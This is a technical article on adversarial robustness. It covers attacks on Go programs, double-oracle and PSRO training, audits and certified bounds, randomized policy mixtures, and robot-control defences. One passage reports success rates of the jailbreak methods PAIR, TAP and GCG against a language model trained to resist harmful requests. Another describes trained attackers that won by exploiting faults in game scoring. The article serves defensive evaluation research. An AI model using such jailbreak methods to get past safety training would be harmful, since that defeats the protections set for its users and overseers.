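| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
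| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | New attacker, early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | New attacker, later start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high only because the transformer had relatively little training.

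The first defence shows that a network can beat known attacks and still be exploitable. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attackers in the table. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the other's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older ring attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games against the repaired network. It also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained specifically against that network, so the earlier test had understated the December network's weakness.

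In the second defence, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and the final defender beat all eight earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker beat it with another variant of the ring, and two attackers trained without access to the intermediate defenders also beat it. Those two won less often when the defender searched more, with win rates of only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The retraining also seems to have weakened the defender's ordinary play, since the final defender lost 66% of its games to the network it started from.

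One simple reply, capturing the stones inside the ring in time, works against nearly all of these variants, so humans hardly notice the differences between them. The networks learned to handle each variant without learning this general rule.

Over nine rounds, training attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for training defenders. Even so, the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak, which made the defenders they faced look robust. The ninth attacker later beat those defenders too. A flat learning curve is also weak evidence that a defender is robust. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

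Reports from 2026 don't suggest that the weakness has gone, but they are anecdotal. In August, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, told a livestream audience that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently incompetent moves, even after giving the program nine stones. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start while the program had 20 seconds per move. That match may be relevant to KataGo's strength but not to its exploitability.

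### How repeated retraining differs from double oracle

Repeated retraining looks like double oracle because attack and defence take turns, but it has no restricted game and no equilibrium.

| | Repeated retraining in Go | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender deploys | The latest network | A mixture of all networks so far |
| What a new defender trains against | The latest attacker in 18% of games, itself in 82% | The equilibrium mixture of all attacks so far |
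| What a new attacker trains against | The latest defender | The equilibrium mixture of all defenders so far |
| When it stops | When the compute runs out | When the ceiling and floor meet |

The Go result therefore does not test double oracle. Tseng and colleagues did not try PSRO but name it as a possible route to robustness, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust than self-play but require more computation.

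Keeping the old defenders would not have helped in this series, however, because the ninth attacker beats every one of them and so beats any mixture of them. Forgetting old attacks wasn't the problem either, because the games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data. Each new network generally beat all the older opponents, much as in the bigger-number game, where double oracle also plays only the newest strategy in every round. PSRO would have trained different networks from the second round on, and nobody knows whether those would have learned the general rule.

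Go also provides no evidence about the benefit of mixing. It has no hidden information, so some deterministic policy is optimal, and a defender who found it would not need to randomise.

Two difficulties do also apply to PSRO. It trains its attackers with deep reinforcement learning, which missed working attacks in several rounds of these experiments. It also needs a new attacker in every round. Training each attacker took 568 GPU-days on average here, so a hundred rounds would take 56,800 GPU-days for the attackers alone. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's entire training up to May 2024 took about 41,500 GPU-days.

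### An audit before deployment

An operator can begin the audit once the best recorded gap has stopped improving. The first step is to freeze the mixture and all the settings it will have in deployment. Tseng and colleagues found that some attackers did much better in training than in evaluation until they matched the victim's settings in both. The operator should also fix the claimed floor, the test budget and the rule for passing before seeing any results. The audit then has five parts:

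1. **Several new seeds.** Train new attackers from different random weights, and others from the strongest known attacks. This catches failures due to chance or a bad starting point, like those in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the Go experiment.
2. **A different algorithm.** This catches attacks that the training method tends to miss however often it runs. If PPO trained the attackers in the loop, the tester could add tree search or a method that doesn't use gradients. One example is MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a fast search for adversarial situations that needs no training and works with any type of agent.
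3. **A larger budget than the loop's.** This catches attacks that take a long time to learn. The tester should record the score at several points, since a score that is still falling when the budget runs out means that the test ended too early.
4. **An attack on the whole mixture.** An attacker with a memory faces a newly drawn policy in each episode. This catches attacks that do moderate damage to every policy.
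5. **A held-out family of attacks.** The operator sets aside one kind of attack within the threat set and never uses it in the loop. This catches a defence that works only against the style of attack it trained on.

The fourth part can't be replaced by attacking each policy separately. Suppose we add an attack A5, which limits both policies to a score of 45, to the game solved by hand, where the mixture plays D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6. The best attack on D1 alone is A2, which limits it to 30, and the best attack on D2 alone is A1, which limits it to 40. The mixture scores 60 against A1 or A2 but only 45 against A5, and searching for the best attack on each policy separately would never find A5.

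*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* trained a language model to defend against a learned attacker. In testing, that attacker succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests. PAIR and TAP, two outside methods that also write readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build strings that often look like nonsense, succeeded on 25.3%. Without GCG, the highest success rate the audit measured would have been 11.3%, less than half of GCG's.

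If an attack succeeds, someone should look at the episodes before counting it, because the result may reveal a fault in the payoff function instead of a weakness in the policy. The Go attack found by Timbers and colleagues won because the software counted dead stones that human players would have removed. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers learned to drag games out to the move limit, when the software scored an unfinished board. If the payoff function is at fault, the operator has to correct the scoring and repeat the affected runs.

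When a valid attack pushes the mixture below its claimed floor, the operator adds it to the attacker's population and continues the loop. Neither that attack nor close variants of it can serve as a held-out test again, so each later audit needs new seeds and preferably a new family of attacks. The operator can stop when an audit lowers the floor by less than a margin set in advance. If the money runs out first, the mixture may still be worth deploying, but with the lower floor as its claim.

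### Reporting the outcome

The headline figure should be the mixture's lowest score against any valid attack, measured again on new episodes because choosing the lowest of many noisy results exaggerates the damage. If ten attackers each reduce the mixture's true success rate to 60%, and the tester runs 100 episodes with each, the lowest measured rate will be about 52% on average.

A good report might read: "The lowest success rate we found was 47% (95% interval 45 to 49, from 2,400 new episodes). We used three algorithms to train 30 attackers, each with four times the training budget of an attacker in the loop. The true minimum may be lower." The report should also list the failed runs and give the result for each algorithm and family.

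If n independent runs of the same procedure all fail to break the claimed floor, then with 95% confidence the chance that one run succeeds is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 9.5% after thirty. It applies only to that procedure with that budget, and a different algorithm may succeed every time.

The report should also state how much compute the best attack requires. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, although the first is much harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the least compute needed to train an attacker to a given win rate. Tests can give only an upper limit on this amount. For the defender after nine rounds of retraining, training an attacker to an 81% win rate at 512 visits takes at most 5% of the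 compute used to train the defender.

### Certified bounds

All these tests give upper bounds on the floor. A certificate would add a lower bound by proving that no attack in the threat set can push the score below a certain number. The true floor would then lie between the certified score and the lowest score found.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the cycle of attacks and defenses that such proofs are meant to end. Training on attacked images stopped simple one-step attacks on image classifiers, so researchers developed multi-step attacks. Defensive distillation, another training method, countered those until further attacks broke it too. A valid certificate can't fail in this way, but it doesn't make a system secure, because an attacker can still use anything outside the certified threat set.

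One approach for a neural policy is to calculate the range of values each neuron can take when every sensor reading may shift by up to ε. The output ranges bound the actions an attacker could cause, but they are usually too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, such errors can grow from layer to layer.

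Let A(s) be the set of actions that the ranges can't rule out in state s. If the environment has a known, finite model, a certified score L(s) follows from assuming the worst of these actions at every step:

L(s) = min over a in A(s) of [r(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′)].

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. This is practical for problems with a manageable number of states, such as the 10 by 10 grid described earlier. Long runs are harder to certify, even if the network is easy to analyse. Suppose the proof covers 99.9% of steps and we have to count any run with an uncovered step as a failure. If uncovered steps occur independently, only 37% of 1,000-step runs have none, so the certified success rate can't exceed 37%.

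Another problem is that the simplest certificate for a mixture cannot show any benefit from mixing. This certificate is the weighted average of the members' certified scores, so it can never exceed the best member's own guarantee. In the game solved by hand, the average is 36, which is what the mixture would guarantee if the attacker knew which policy was drawn, but the true floor is 60 because the attacker doesn't know.

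To capture the benefit, the proof has to consider the same attack against all members at once. One way is to divide the threat set into small regions and certify a score c_i(G) for each policy i against every attack in region G. Then

F ≥ min over G of (sum over i of x_i · c_i(G)).

With A1 and A2 in separate regions, this gives the full 60. The number of regions limits the method. If each parameter's range is cut into ten parts, the method needs only 100 regions for an attacker who sets two parameters at the start of a run, like the one in FARR's robot tests. For an attacker who shifts ten sensor readings, it needs 10¹⁰ regions for one time step, and each further step multiplies that number by 10¹⁰.

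## Deploying a mixture of policies

After the audit, the operator has a set of frozen networks and a probability for each. In the 4 by 4 game, the operator uses D1 with probability 0.4 and D2 with probability 0.6, and this mixture scores at least 60 on average against A1 to A4. That minimum holds in deployment only if the operator draws a policy at random before every episode and the attacker can neither learn nor influence the result.

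### Keeping the draw hidden

As in the game solved by hand, an attacker who learns which policy was drawn can lower the average to 36. D3 has probability zero in the equilibrium, but it scores at least 50 when deployed alone. An operator who can't keep the draw secret should therefore deploy D3.

If the draw leaks in only a fraction r of episodes, the mixture's floor is 60 − 24r. D3 becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 42%. The draw can leak through a predictable random seed, a log that names the active network, or differences in how long the networks take to respond.

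Keeping the same policy for several episodes also reveals it to the attacker. Suppose the operator draws a policy once every two episodes, and the attacker sees whether the defender succeeded in the first. The attacker starts with A1, against which the defender averages 60.

- If the defender fails (40% of the time), the probability that D2 is running rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The attacker repeats A1, and the defender's average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45.
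- If the defender succeeds, the probability that D1 is running rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The attacker switches to A2, and the average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50.

The average for the second episode is 48, already below what D3 guarantees. With more episodes per draw, it approaches 36.

### Attackers who watch before acting

An attacker may also identify which policy is running during an episode. Suppose that in a harmless opening situation D1 turns left 90% of the time and D2 20% of the time. The probability that D1 is running rises from 0.4 to 0.75 after one left turn and to 0.93 after two. An attacker who can query the running policy on inputs of its choice will pick those on which the networks disagree most, so it may need only a few queries.

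A1 to A4 don't react to the policy's behaviour, so the floor of 60 doesn't apply to an attacker who watches the policy first and then chooses one of these attacks. Watching first is a separate attack with its own column in the payoff matrix. If watching identifies the policy perfectly and carries no penalty for the attacker, the column contains each policy's worst-case payoff, which is 30, 40, 50 and 20 for D1 to D4. The attacker then always watches, the defender always plays D3, and the value of the game is 50.

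If the double oracle loop trained only attackers that couldn't observe the policy's responses and remember them, the operator can limit the number of queries per episode. The guaranteed minimum performance then depends on that limit.

### Turning the mixture into one policy

By Kuhn's theorem, the operator can also replace the initial draw with a single equivalent policy that randomises at every step, as long as that policy remembers the whole episode. McAleer and colleagues call this kind of equivalence realisation-equivalence, meaning that two policies reach each state of the game with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. The single policy therefore has the same average score as the mixture against every attack that can't see the draw.

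Let x_i be the probability of network i, and let h be the history so far, meaning all the defender's observations and actions. The weight of network i after h is proportional to

x_i · (probability that network i would have taken each past action, multiplied together).

The operator rescales the weights to add up to 1, averages the networks' action probabilities with these weights, and samples an action. The environment and the attacker also affect how likely h is, but they contribute the same factor for every network. This factor cancels when the weights are rescaled, so the defender doesn't need to know which attack it is facing.

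For example, suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle in two steps and succeeds only if it goes the same way both times. The mixture chooses one network with probability 0.4, and that network goes left 90% of the time at each step. It chooses the other with probability 0.6, and that one goes left 20% of the time. At the first step, the single policy goes left with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

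If it went left, the first network's weight rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the probability of going left again is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. If it went right, the first network's weight drops to 0.08, and the probability of going left is 0.25.

Averaging the outputs with the fixed weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives a different policy, which goes left with probability 0.48 at both steps.

| Path | One draw per episode | Updated weights | Fixed weights |
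|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| Left, right | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Right, left | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Right, right | 39% | 39% | 27% |
| Success | 74% | 74% | 50% |

Using fixed weights is equivalent to drawing a network independently at every step. This does no harm in some games. In the laser tag game of McMahan, Gordon and Blum, the opponent could redraw the sensor positions at every step without changing the expected cost, because the robot can't see the sensors and the costs add up across steps.

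The robot's mixture of paths in that game is also equivalent to a simpler random policy that depends only on the robot's current location. McMahan, Gordon and Blum construct this policy by averaging how often the paths visit each location and take each action there. The sensors affect costs but not movement, so these frequencies are the same for every sensor placement. An attacker who alters observations would change the frequencies, and the defender would need the full history again.

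A single policy with updated mixture weights has no initial draw for an attacker to discover. An attacker who watches its actions still learns as much as before, since the actions have the same probabilities. The operator also has to run every network at every step, and any network with a memory has to receive the actions the robot took, including those that network would rarely have chosen.

### Distilling the mixture into one network

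To avoid running all the networks, the operator can train one new network to imitate the mixture, which is called distillation. Neural fictitious self-play similarly trains a network on the stored actions of its past best responses. For a PSRO mixture, the operator would record many episodes, each controlled by one network drawn from the mixture, and train the new network to predict the actions from the history. The recorded actions occur with the right frequencies after each history, so a perfect imitator would reproduce the mixture's behavior without calculating the updated weights.

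A network without memory can't do this. In the obstacle example, 48% of second steps go left, so the network would learn the fixed-weight policy and succeed half the time. A network that outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error may do even worse, because the average of left and right points at the obstacle. Always taking the most probable action removes the randomness.

Small errors in imitation can also add up. Suppose the new network can be made to choose the same action as the mixture at each step, except with probability η. Over T steps, the two behave differently in at most a fraction Tη of episodes. With η = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is up to 10% of episodes, and a floor of 60 could fall to 50.

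This bound holds only if the error is at most η after every history that any attack could cause. The recordings cover only histories that occurred under known attacks, so a new attack may lead the network into situations where it imitates badly. The operator should therefore audit the distilled network as a new policy.

### Randomised classifiers and stronger attacks

An image classifier makes a single decision, so there is no history to weight. This makes classifiers a simple way to test whether mixing helps, but researchers have disagreed about the answer.

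Pinot and colleagues built their mixture by hardening one classifier, generating attacks on it, and training a second classifier on the attacked images. They used the first classifier 80% of the time and the second 20%. To measure the 55% accuracy reported earlier, they used an attack that changed each image in the direction that most increased the two classifiers' average loss, weighted by how often each was used.

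*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* showed that this attack can fail even when a successful alteration exists. Suppose a small push to the left fools one classifier and a small push upwards fools the other. Following the average loss may lead to a diagonal push that fools neither. The paper's own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. At each step, it adjusts the alteration to fool that classifier and keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise.

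| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the average-loss attack | Accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture built with Pinot and colleagues' method | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Three classifiers trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4% | 14.9% |

A single hardened classifier of the same size kept 45.7% accuracy under a standard attack. The mixture built with Pinot and colleagues' method did worse than the single one on all four image sets and all five network designs tested. Restarting the average-loss attack ten times from random points didn't expose the weakness, because each restart optimized the same wrong objective.

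Each of the three classifiers in the second row got about 87% of images right under attacks designed for the others, which made them look like an ideal mixture. ARC reduced accuracy far more by searching for alterations that worked on several classifiers at once.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives an exact condition for two classifiers. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under attack, and let m be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same alteration. Mixing helps if and only if

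m > |e₁ − e₂|.

The best mixture then uses both classifiers equally often, and its error rate is (e₁ + e₂ − m) / 2. With error rates of 50% and 54% and m = 10%, mixing lowers the error to 47%. With the same error rates but m = 3%, the operator should always use the better classifier.

Here the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each image, and each alteration either fools a given classifier or doesn't. The entries in the 4 by 4 game are average success rates, which is why equal probabilities weren't optimal there.

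The condition also explains why the first mixture in the table fails. Its second classifier is wrong on every image under attack, so m would have to be larger than the first classifier's accuracy under attack. That is hard to achieve because alterations that fool one network often fool another.

### When one deterministic classifier is enough

A mixture may be more robust than each of its members and still be no more robust than some other deterministic classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that with two classes, for any mixture, there is a deterministic classifier at least as robust. This classifier answers "class 1" whenever the members voting for class 1 have a total probability above some threshold. The mixture's error under attack equals the average error under attack of these threshold classifiers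 over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture.

In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, the equal mixture has an error of 3/4 under attack. If the threshold is below one half, the threshold classifier gives the second class's label to everything below −1/2 or above +1/2, and the attacker can fool it on every point, so its error is 1. If the threshold is one half or higher, the classifier assigns every point to the class at 0, and its error is 1/2. The average of the two errors is 3/4, which matches the theorem. The second classifier has a lower error than the mixture even though it ignores its input.

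Meunier and colleagues' result still holds, because it compares mixtures with the classifiers the defender is allowed to use. If the threshold classifier is outside that set, a mixture can be the best option available. A mixture of M equally probable members has only M threshold classifiers, so an operator can test them all.

The theorem fails with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five images, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can make any two neighbours look identical. A deterministic classifier gives the shared image one label, so it can protect at most one of each pair of neighbours and at most two of the five images. Its error is therefore at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose between the two possible labels with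 equal probability, which reduces the error to 1/2.

With two classes, the labels around such a ring have to alternate, so the number of images is even. A deterministic classifier can then protect every second image, and randomising gains nothing. The 2025 paper constructs cases with many classes in which randomising lowers the error by almost 1/2. These results compare the best possible classifiers, so we can't infer from them how much a mixture of trained networks would gain.

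The advantage can also disappear if the attacker can try repeatedly. The 2023 paper mentions a threat model in which the attacker makes N independent attempts and needs only one error. In the ring, the random classifier withstands all ten of ten attempts on an image with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The deterministic classifier protects two of the five images no matter how often the attacker tries. If one failure is as bad as many, the operator should treat the whole series of attempts as one episode when defining the payoff.

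Some decisions also need to be repeatable, so that the same input always gets the same answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this by fixing a set of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. The number of draws must grow with the logarithm of the number of possible alterations. The vote is reliable on inputs where the random classifier errs clearly less than half the time. If the classifier's average error is 10%, at most 25% of inputs can have an error of 40% or more. In the ring, the error is 50% on every image, so the vote isn't guaranteed to be right on any of them.

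Voting can also reduce a game-theoretic mixture to a single policy. In the 4 by 4 game, D2 has more than half the probability, so it would win every weighted vote, and the floor would fall from 60 to 40.

### Storage and running costs

A mixture with one draw per episode takes about as much computation to run as a single network, since only one network runs in each episode. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that recent deterministic ensembles need four to five times as much computation as a single network, because they run every member on every input. The paper's training method, BARRE, produced mixtures that were about as robust as such an ensemble but ran only one member at a time. A mixture may therefore be worth using on a device with little computing power, even where a deterministic ensemble would be equally robust.

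| Form of deployment | Networks stored | Networks run per step |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per episode | All with positive probability | 1 |
| Single policy with updated weights | All with positive probability | All with positive probability |
| Distilled network | 1 | 1 |

Storage is rarely a problem for robot policies. A network with 33,000 weights takes about 130 kilobytes at 32 bits per weight, so a hundred of them fit in 13 megabytes. But twenty networks with a billion weights each take 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Loading a large network only when it is drawn saves memory, but the delay could reveal to an adversary which network was drawn.

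The operator can leave out networks with probability zero, such as D3, and often some with low probability too. Leaving out networks with a total probability of p and rescaling the rest lowers the floor by at most p times the score range, so leaving out 2% lowers it by at most 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The operator should archive the unused networks if the loop might resume after a later attack.

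Training the policies in a mixture is usually a much greater burden than storing them. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two, three and four image classifiers, which took about four, eight and twelve times as long as training one classifier to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by a little over one percentage point. The true gain may be smaller, because they measured accuracy using attacks adapted to the mixture's average loss, an approach that *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* later showed to be unreliable.

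## Results in robot control and network defence

Liang and colleagues ran the most complete test of PSRO on simulated robots with GRAD, a method they designed for attacks that can't change quickly from one step to the next. They used five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. All the policies and attacks were small recurrent networks trained with PPO.

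To test a finished defender, Liang and colleagues trained attackers against it from scratch, some with the coupling limit and some without. They recorded the average reward over 100 episodes under the strongest attack, using the defender with the median result out of ten seeds.

### GRAD's scores

For attacks on observations, GRAD had three main competitors. PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training a defender and an attacker, and a second version does so with temporally coupled attacks. WocaR-PPO estimates the lowest reward an attacker could force, without training an attacker. Under temporally coupled attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest competitor's. The second version of PA-ATLA-PPO had also trained on such attacks, so training on them doesn't by itself explain GRAD's lead.

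For attacks on actions, the competitors were WocaR-PPO and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17% under ordinary attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. When attacks altered both observations and actions, GRAD led by more than 20% on Humanoid under ordinary attacks. Under coupled attacks, it led by at least 10% on every robot and by 30% on several. Without any attack, it did about as well as the other methods.

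Most of these results appear only in graphs, but Liang and colleagues give exact scores for one other observation attack, in which the coupling limit applies to the average perturbation over the past ten steps.

| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
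| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

The average lead in this table is 19%, well below 45%, so the size of GRAD's advantage depends a lot on the attack.

Liang and colleagues also tested GRAD on robots with altered physics, such as a HalfCheetah with limited back movement. GRAD scored 1,369 on this altered robot, which was 20% more than the better of two competing methods but less than a quarter of the 6,047 it scored on the normal robot.

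### Alternating training and adversary populations

Alternating training, which resembles the repeated retraining in Go, improves one defender and one attacker in turn and deploys the last defender. In the game solved by hand, this can cycle forever. The attacker answers D1 with A2, the defender moves to D2, the attacker moves to A1, and the defender returns to D1. Whenever training stops, the deployed policy guarantees only 30 or 40, while a mixture of the same two policies guarantees 60.

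Vinitsky and colleagues tried to make this kind of training more stable in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) by training one defender against several attackers at once, with each attacker equally likely to be drawn for an episode. This prevents the defender from specialising against a single opponent. But the attackers keep changing, they are drawn equally often however dangerous they are, and the result is still one policy. With A1 and A2 equally likely, D1 and D2 both average 60, so the defender may settle on either. A network that randomises could do as well as the mixture, but this training doesn't particularly favour randomising.

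| | Attackers in training | Their probabilities | What the operator deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | The current one | – | The last policy |
| Adversary population | Several, all still learning | Equal | The last policy |
| Double oracle | All so far, frozen | From the restricted equilibrium | A mixture of policies |

### How fair the comparison is

GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, and the alternating methods for 2 or 10 million. If the smaller budgets went to the same robots in both cases, GRAD had five times as many steps on the easy robots and twice as many on the hard ones. PSRO has to divide its steps among many networks, so each GRAD policy may have trained for no longer than a competitor's only policy. Still, Liang and colleagues didn't test how the alternating methods would perform with as many total steps as GRAD.

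We also can't tell from the tests how far any of these defenders is from equilibrium, because each score under attack is only an upper limit on the defender's worst-case score. The ratio between two defenders' scores under attack can therefore be higher or lower than the ratio between their worst-case scores. If one defender scores 2,900 and another 2,000, the first leads by 45%, but a better attack might reduce both to 1,500.

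Liang and colleagues report scores for attacks on observations under PA-AD, the method mentioned earlier in which the network chooses only the direction of the attack. They describe PA-AD as the strongest attack. They also trained GRAD against a coupled version of PA-AD, so its main observation tests don't include a different family of attacks.

### Tests with thousands of attackers

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight methods far more heavily, though GRAD was not among them. Each method trains a single policy. Most add a penalty, SA-Reg, that grows when a small change in the observation could greatly change the policy's action probabilities. An operator normally chooses the penalty's weight by trial and error. Their approach, RaC, adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the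 estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance and lowering it otherwise.

All eight methods trained for 2 million steps with the same network design. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues then trained 2,328 attackers with different settings: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. SA-RL trains a network to choose the altered readings directly. Robust SARSA learns how much each action is worth to the victim and uses that to find damaging readings. Each cell below gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score against any of these attackers.

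| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| SA-Reg alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC with SA-Reg | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC with a pessimistic PPO loss | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

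In a separate test, WocaR, the method behind one of GRAD's strongest competitors, lost nearly all its reward on two robots. The version in the GRAD experiments scored 4,228 on HalfCheetah under the ten-step attack. The attacks differed and the implementations may have too, so this doesn't prove that Liang and colleagues missed a stronger attack, but it is a good reason to test GRAD again with more attackers.

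PA-AD was the most damaging attack family in only 3 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, even though it had more attackers than the other two families together. Robust SARSA was the most damaging in 13 and SA-RL in 8. The differences were often small, but the last method in the table scored 4,510 on HalfCheetah under PA-AD and 3,728 under SA-RL. A tester who used only PA-AD would have overstated that method's worst-case score by almost 800 points.

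These results suggest that a single well-trained policy can be very robust on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, the best one lost less than 4% of its reward under attack, so a mixture could add little there unless it also raised the score without an attack. On Hopper, no method kept a reward above 1,487. A mixture could in principle help a lot there, if any defence can do better under this threat set.

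Andam and colleagues report the most robust agent from a search over settings, while Liang and colleagues report the median of ten seeds. This difference makes Andam and colleagues' newer results look better. The tests took about 1,382 CPU-hours per method and robot, much more than most laboratories use, for policies that trained in two to three hours.

### Defences without a trained attacker

Xu and colleagues developed TCRL for robots that must also respect safety limits. Instead of training an attacker, it estimates the worst outcome one could cause, as WocaR does. It also discourages patterns in the rewards that an attacker could use to predict the robot's behaviour. In four simulated tasks, a ball or a car moved around a circle or along a track and received a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

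Under a temporally coupled attack, TCRL had the lowest average penalty in all four tasks. In the ball-and-circle task, its penalty was 3.84, compared with 25.32 for a policy trained against an attacker and 75.44 for an ordinary policy. Under an attack that had no coupling limit and aimed only to raise the penalty, the policy trained against that kind of attacker did better than TCRL in all four tasks.

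The coupled attack was probably weak. It was meant to lower the reward and raise the penalty, with less weight on the penalty. But TCRL earned more reward under the attack than without it in every task, for example 900 instead of 760 when the car ran along the track, and the penalties rose by less than 4 points. The attacker would have scored better on its own objective by leaving the readings unchanged, which the rules allowed. So the results show that TCRL resists this attacker, but they give little evidence about its worst case. Xu and colleagues didn't compare TCRL with GRAD.

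### Changing the mixture after deployment

A fixed equilibrium mixture protects against the worst attack but doesn't take advantage of weaker ones. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with PROTECTED, a method that trains a small set of policies and adjusts how likely each is to be used during deployment. It searches for policies that are not dominated, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack.

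PROTECTED selects different policies from double oracle. In the 4 by 4 game, playing D1 with probability 0.45 and D2 with probability 0.55 beats D3 against all four attacks, so D3 is dominated. D4 is not dominated, because it is the best policy against an attacker who plays A2 and A4 equally often. PROTECTED would therefore select D4, which the equilibrium never uses.

Before each episode, PROTECTED draws a policy. Afterwards it updates the probabilities using only the reward it received. It divides that reward by the probability of the policy that ran, so that rarely drawn policies aren't at a disadvantage. This avoids the problem with Online Double Oracle, which needs to know how every policy would have done. With k policies, T episodes and a maximum reward of H per episode, the average shortfall compared with the best single policy in hindsight is at most

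2H · √(k ln k / T).

With five policies, it takes about 12,900 episodes to guarantee a shortfall of at most 5% of the maximum. The guarantee also protects against strong attackers in the long run. Some policy in the 4 by 4 game scores at least 60 against any mix of attacks, so the average score approaches at least 60. A fixed equilibrium mixture has an expected score of at least 60 from the first episode, so it is a better starting point for an operator who can't tolerate thousands of episodes under attack.

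PROTECTED improved the performance of MuJoCo robots both with and without attacks. However, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) points out that PROTECTED needs rounds of adaptation to achieve its full results, and therefore also tests a version without them. Comparing an adaptive defence with a frozen one mixes the effect of training with the effect of adapting during deployment.

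### Populations on real quadrotors

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing in recent robotics to a controlled test of population training. It trains both a pursuer and an evader with PPO. The opponent is another aircraft rather than an attacker who corrupts sensor readings, but the training problem is similar.

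They compared three ways of choosing opponents: only the latest one, all earlier ones equally often, or all earlier ones with extra weight on those that are hard to beat. The third method gives opponent j the probability

p_j = 0.7/N + 0.3 · c_j² / (sum of all c²),

where N is the number of opponents and c_j is the share of episodes the learner fails to win against opponent j. Suppose there are two opponents and the learner wins 50% of episodes against one and 90% against the other. It then meets the harder one in 64% of episodes. This rule needs no full payoff table and no equilibrium solver.

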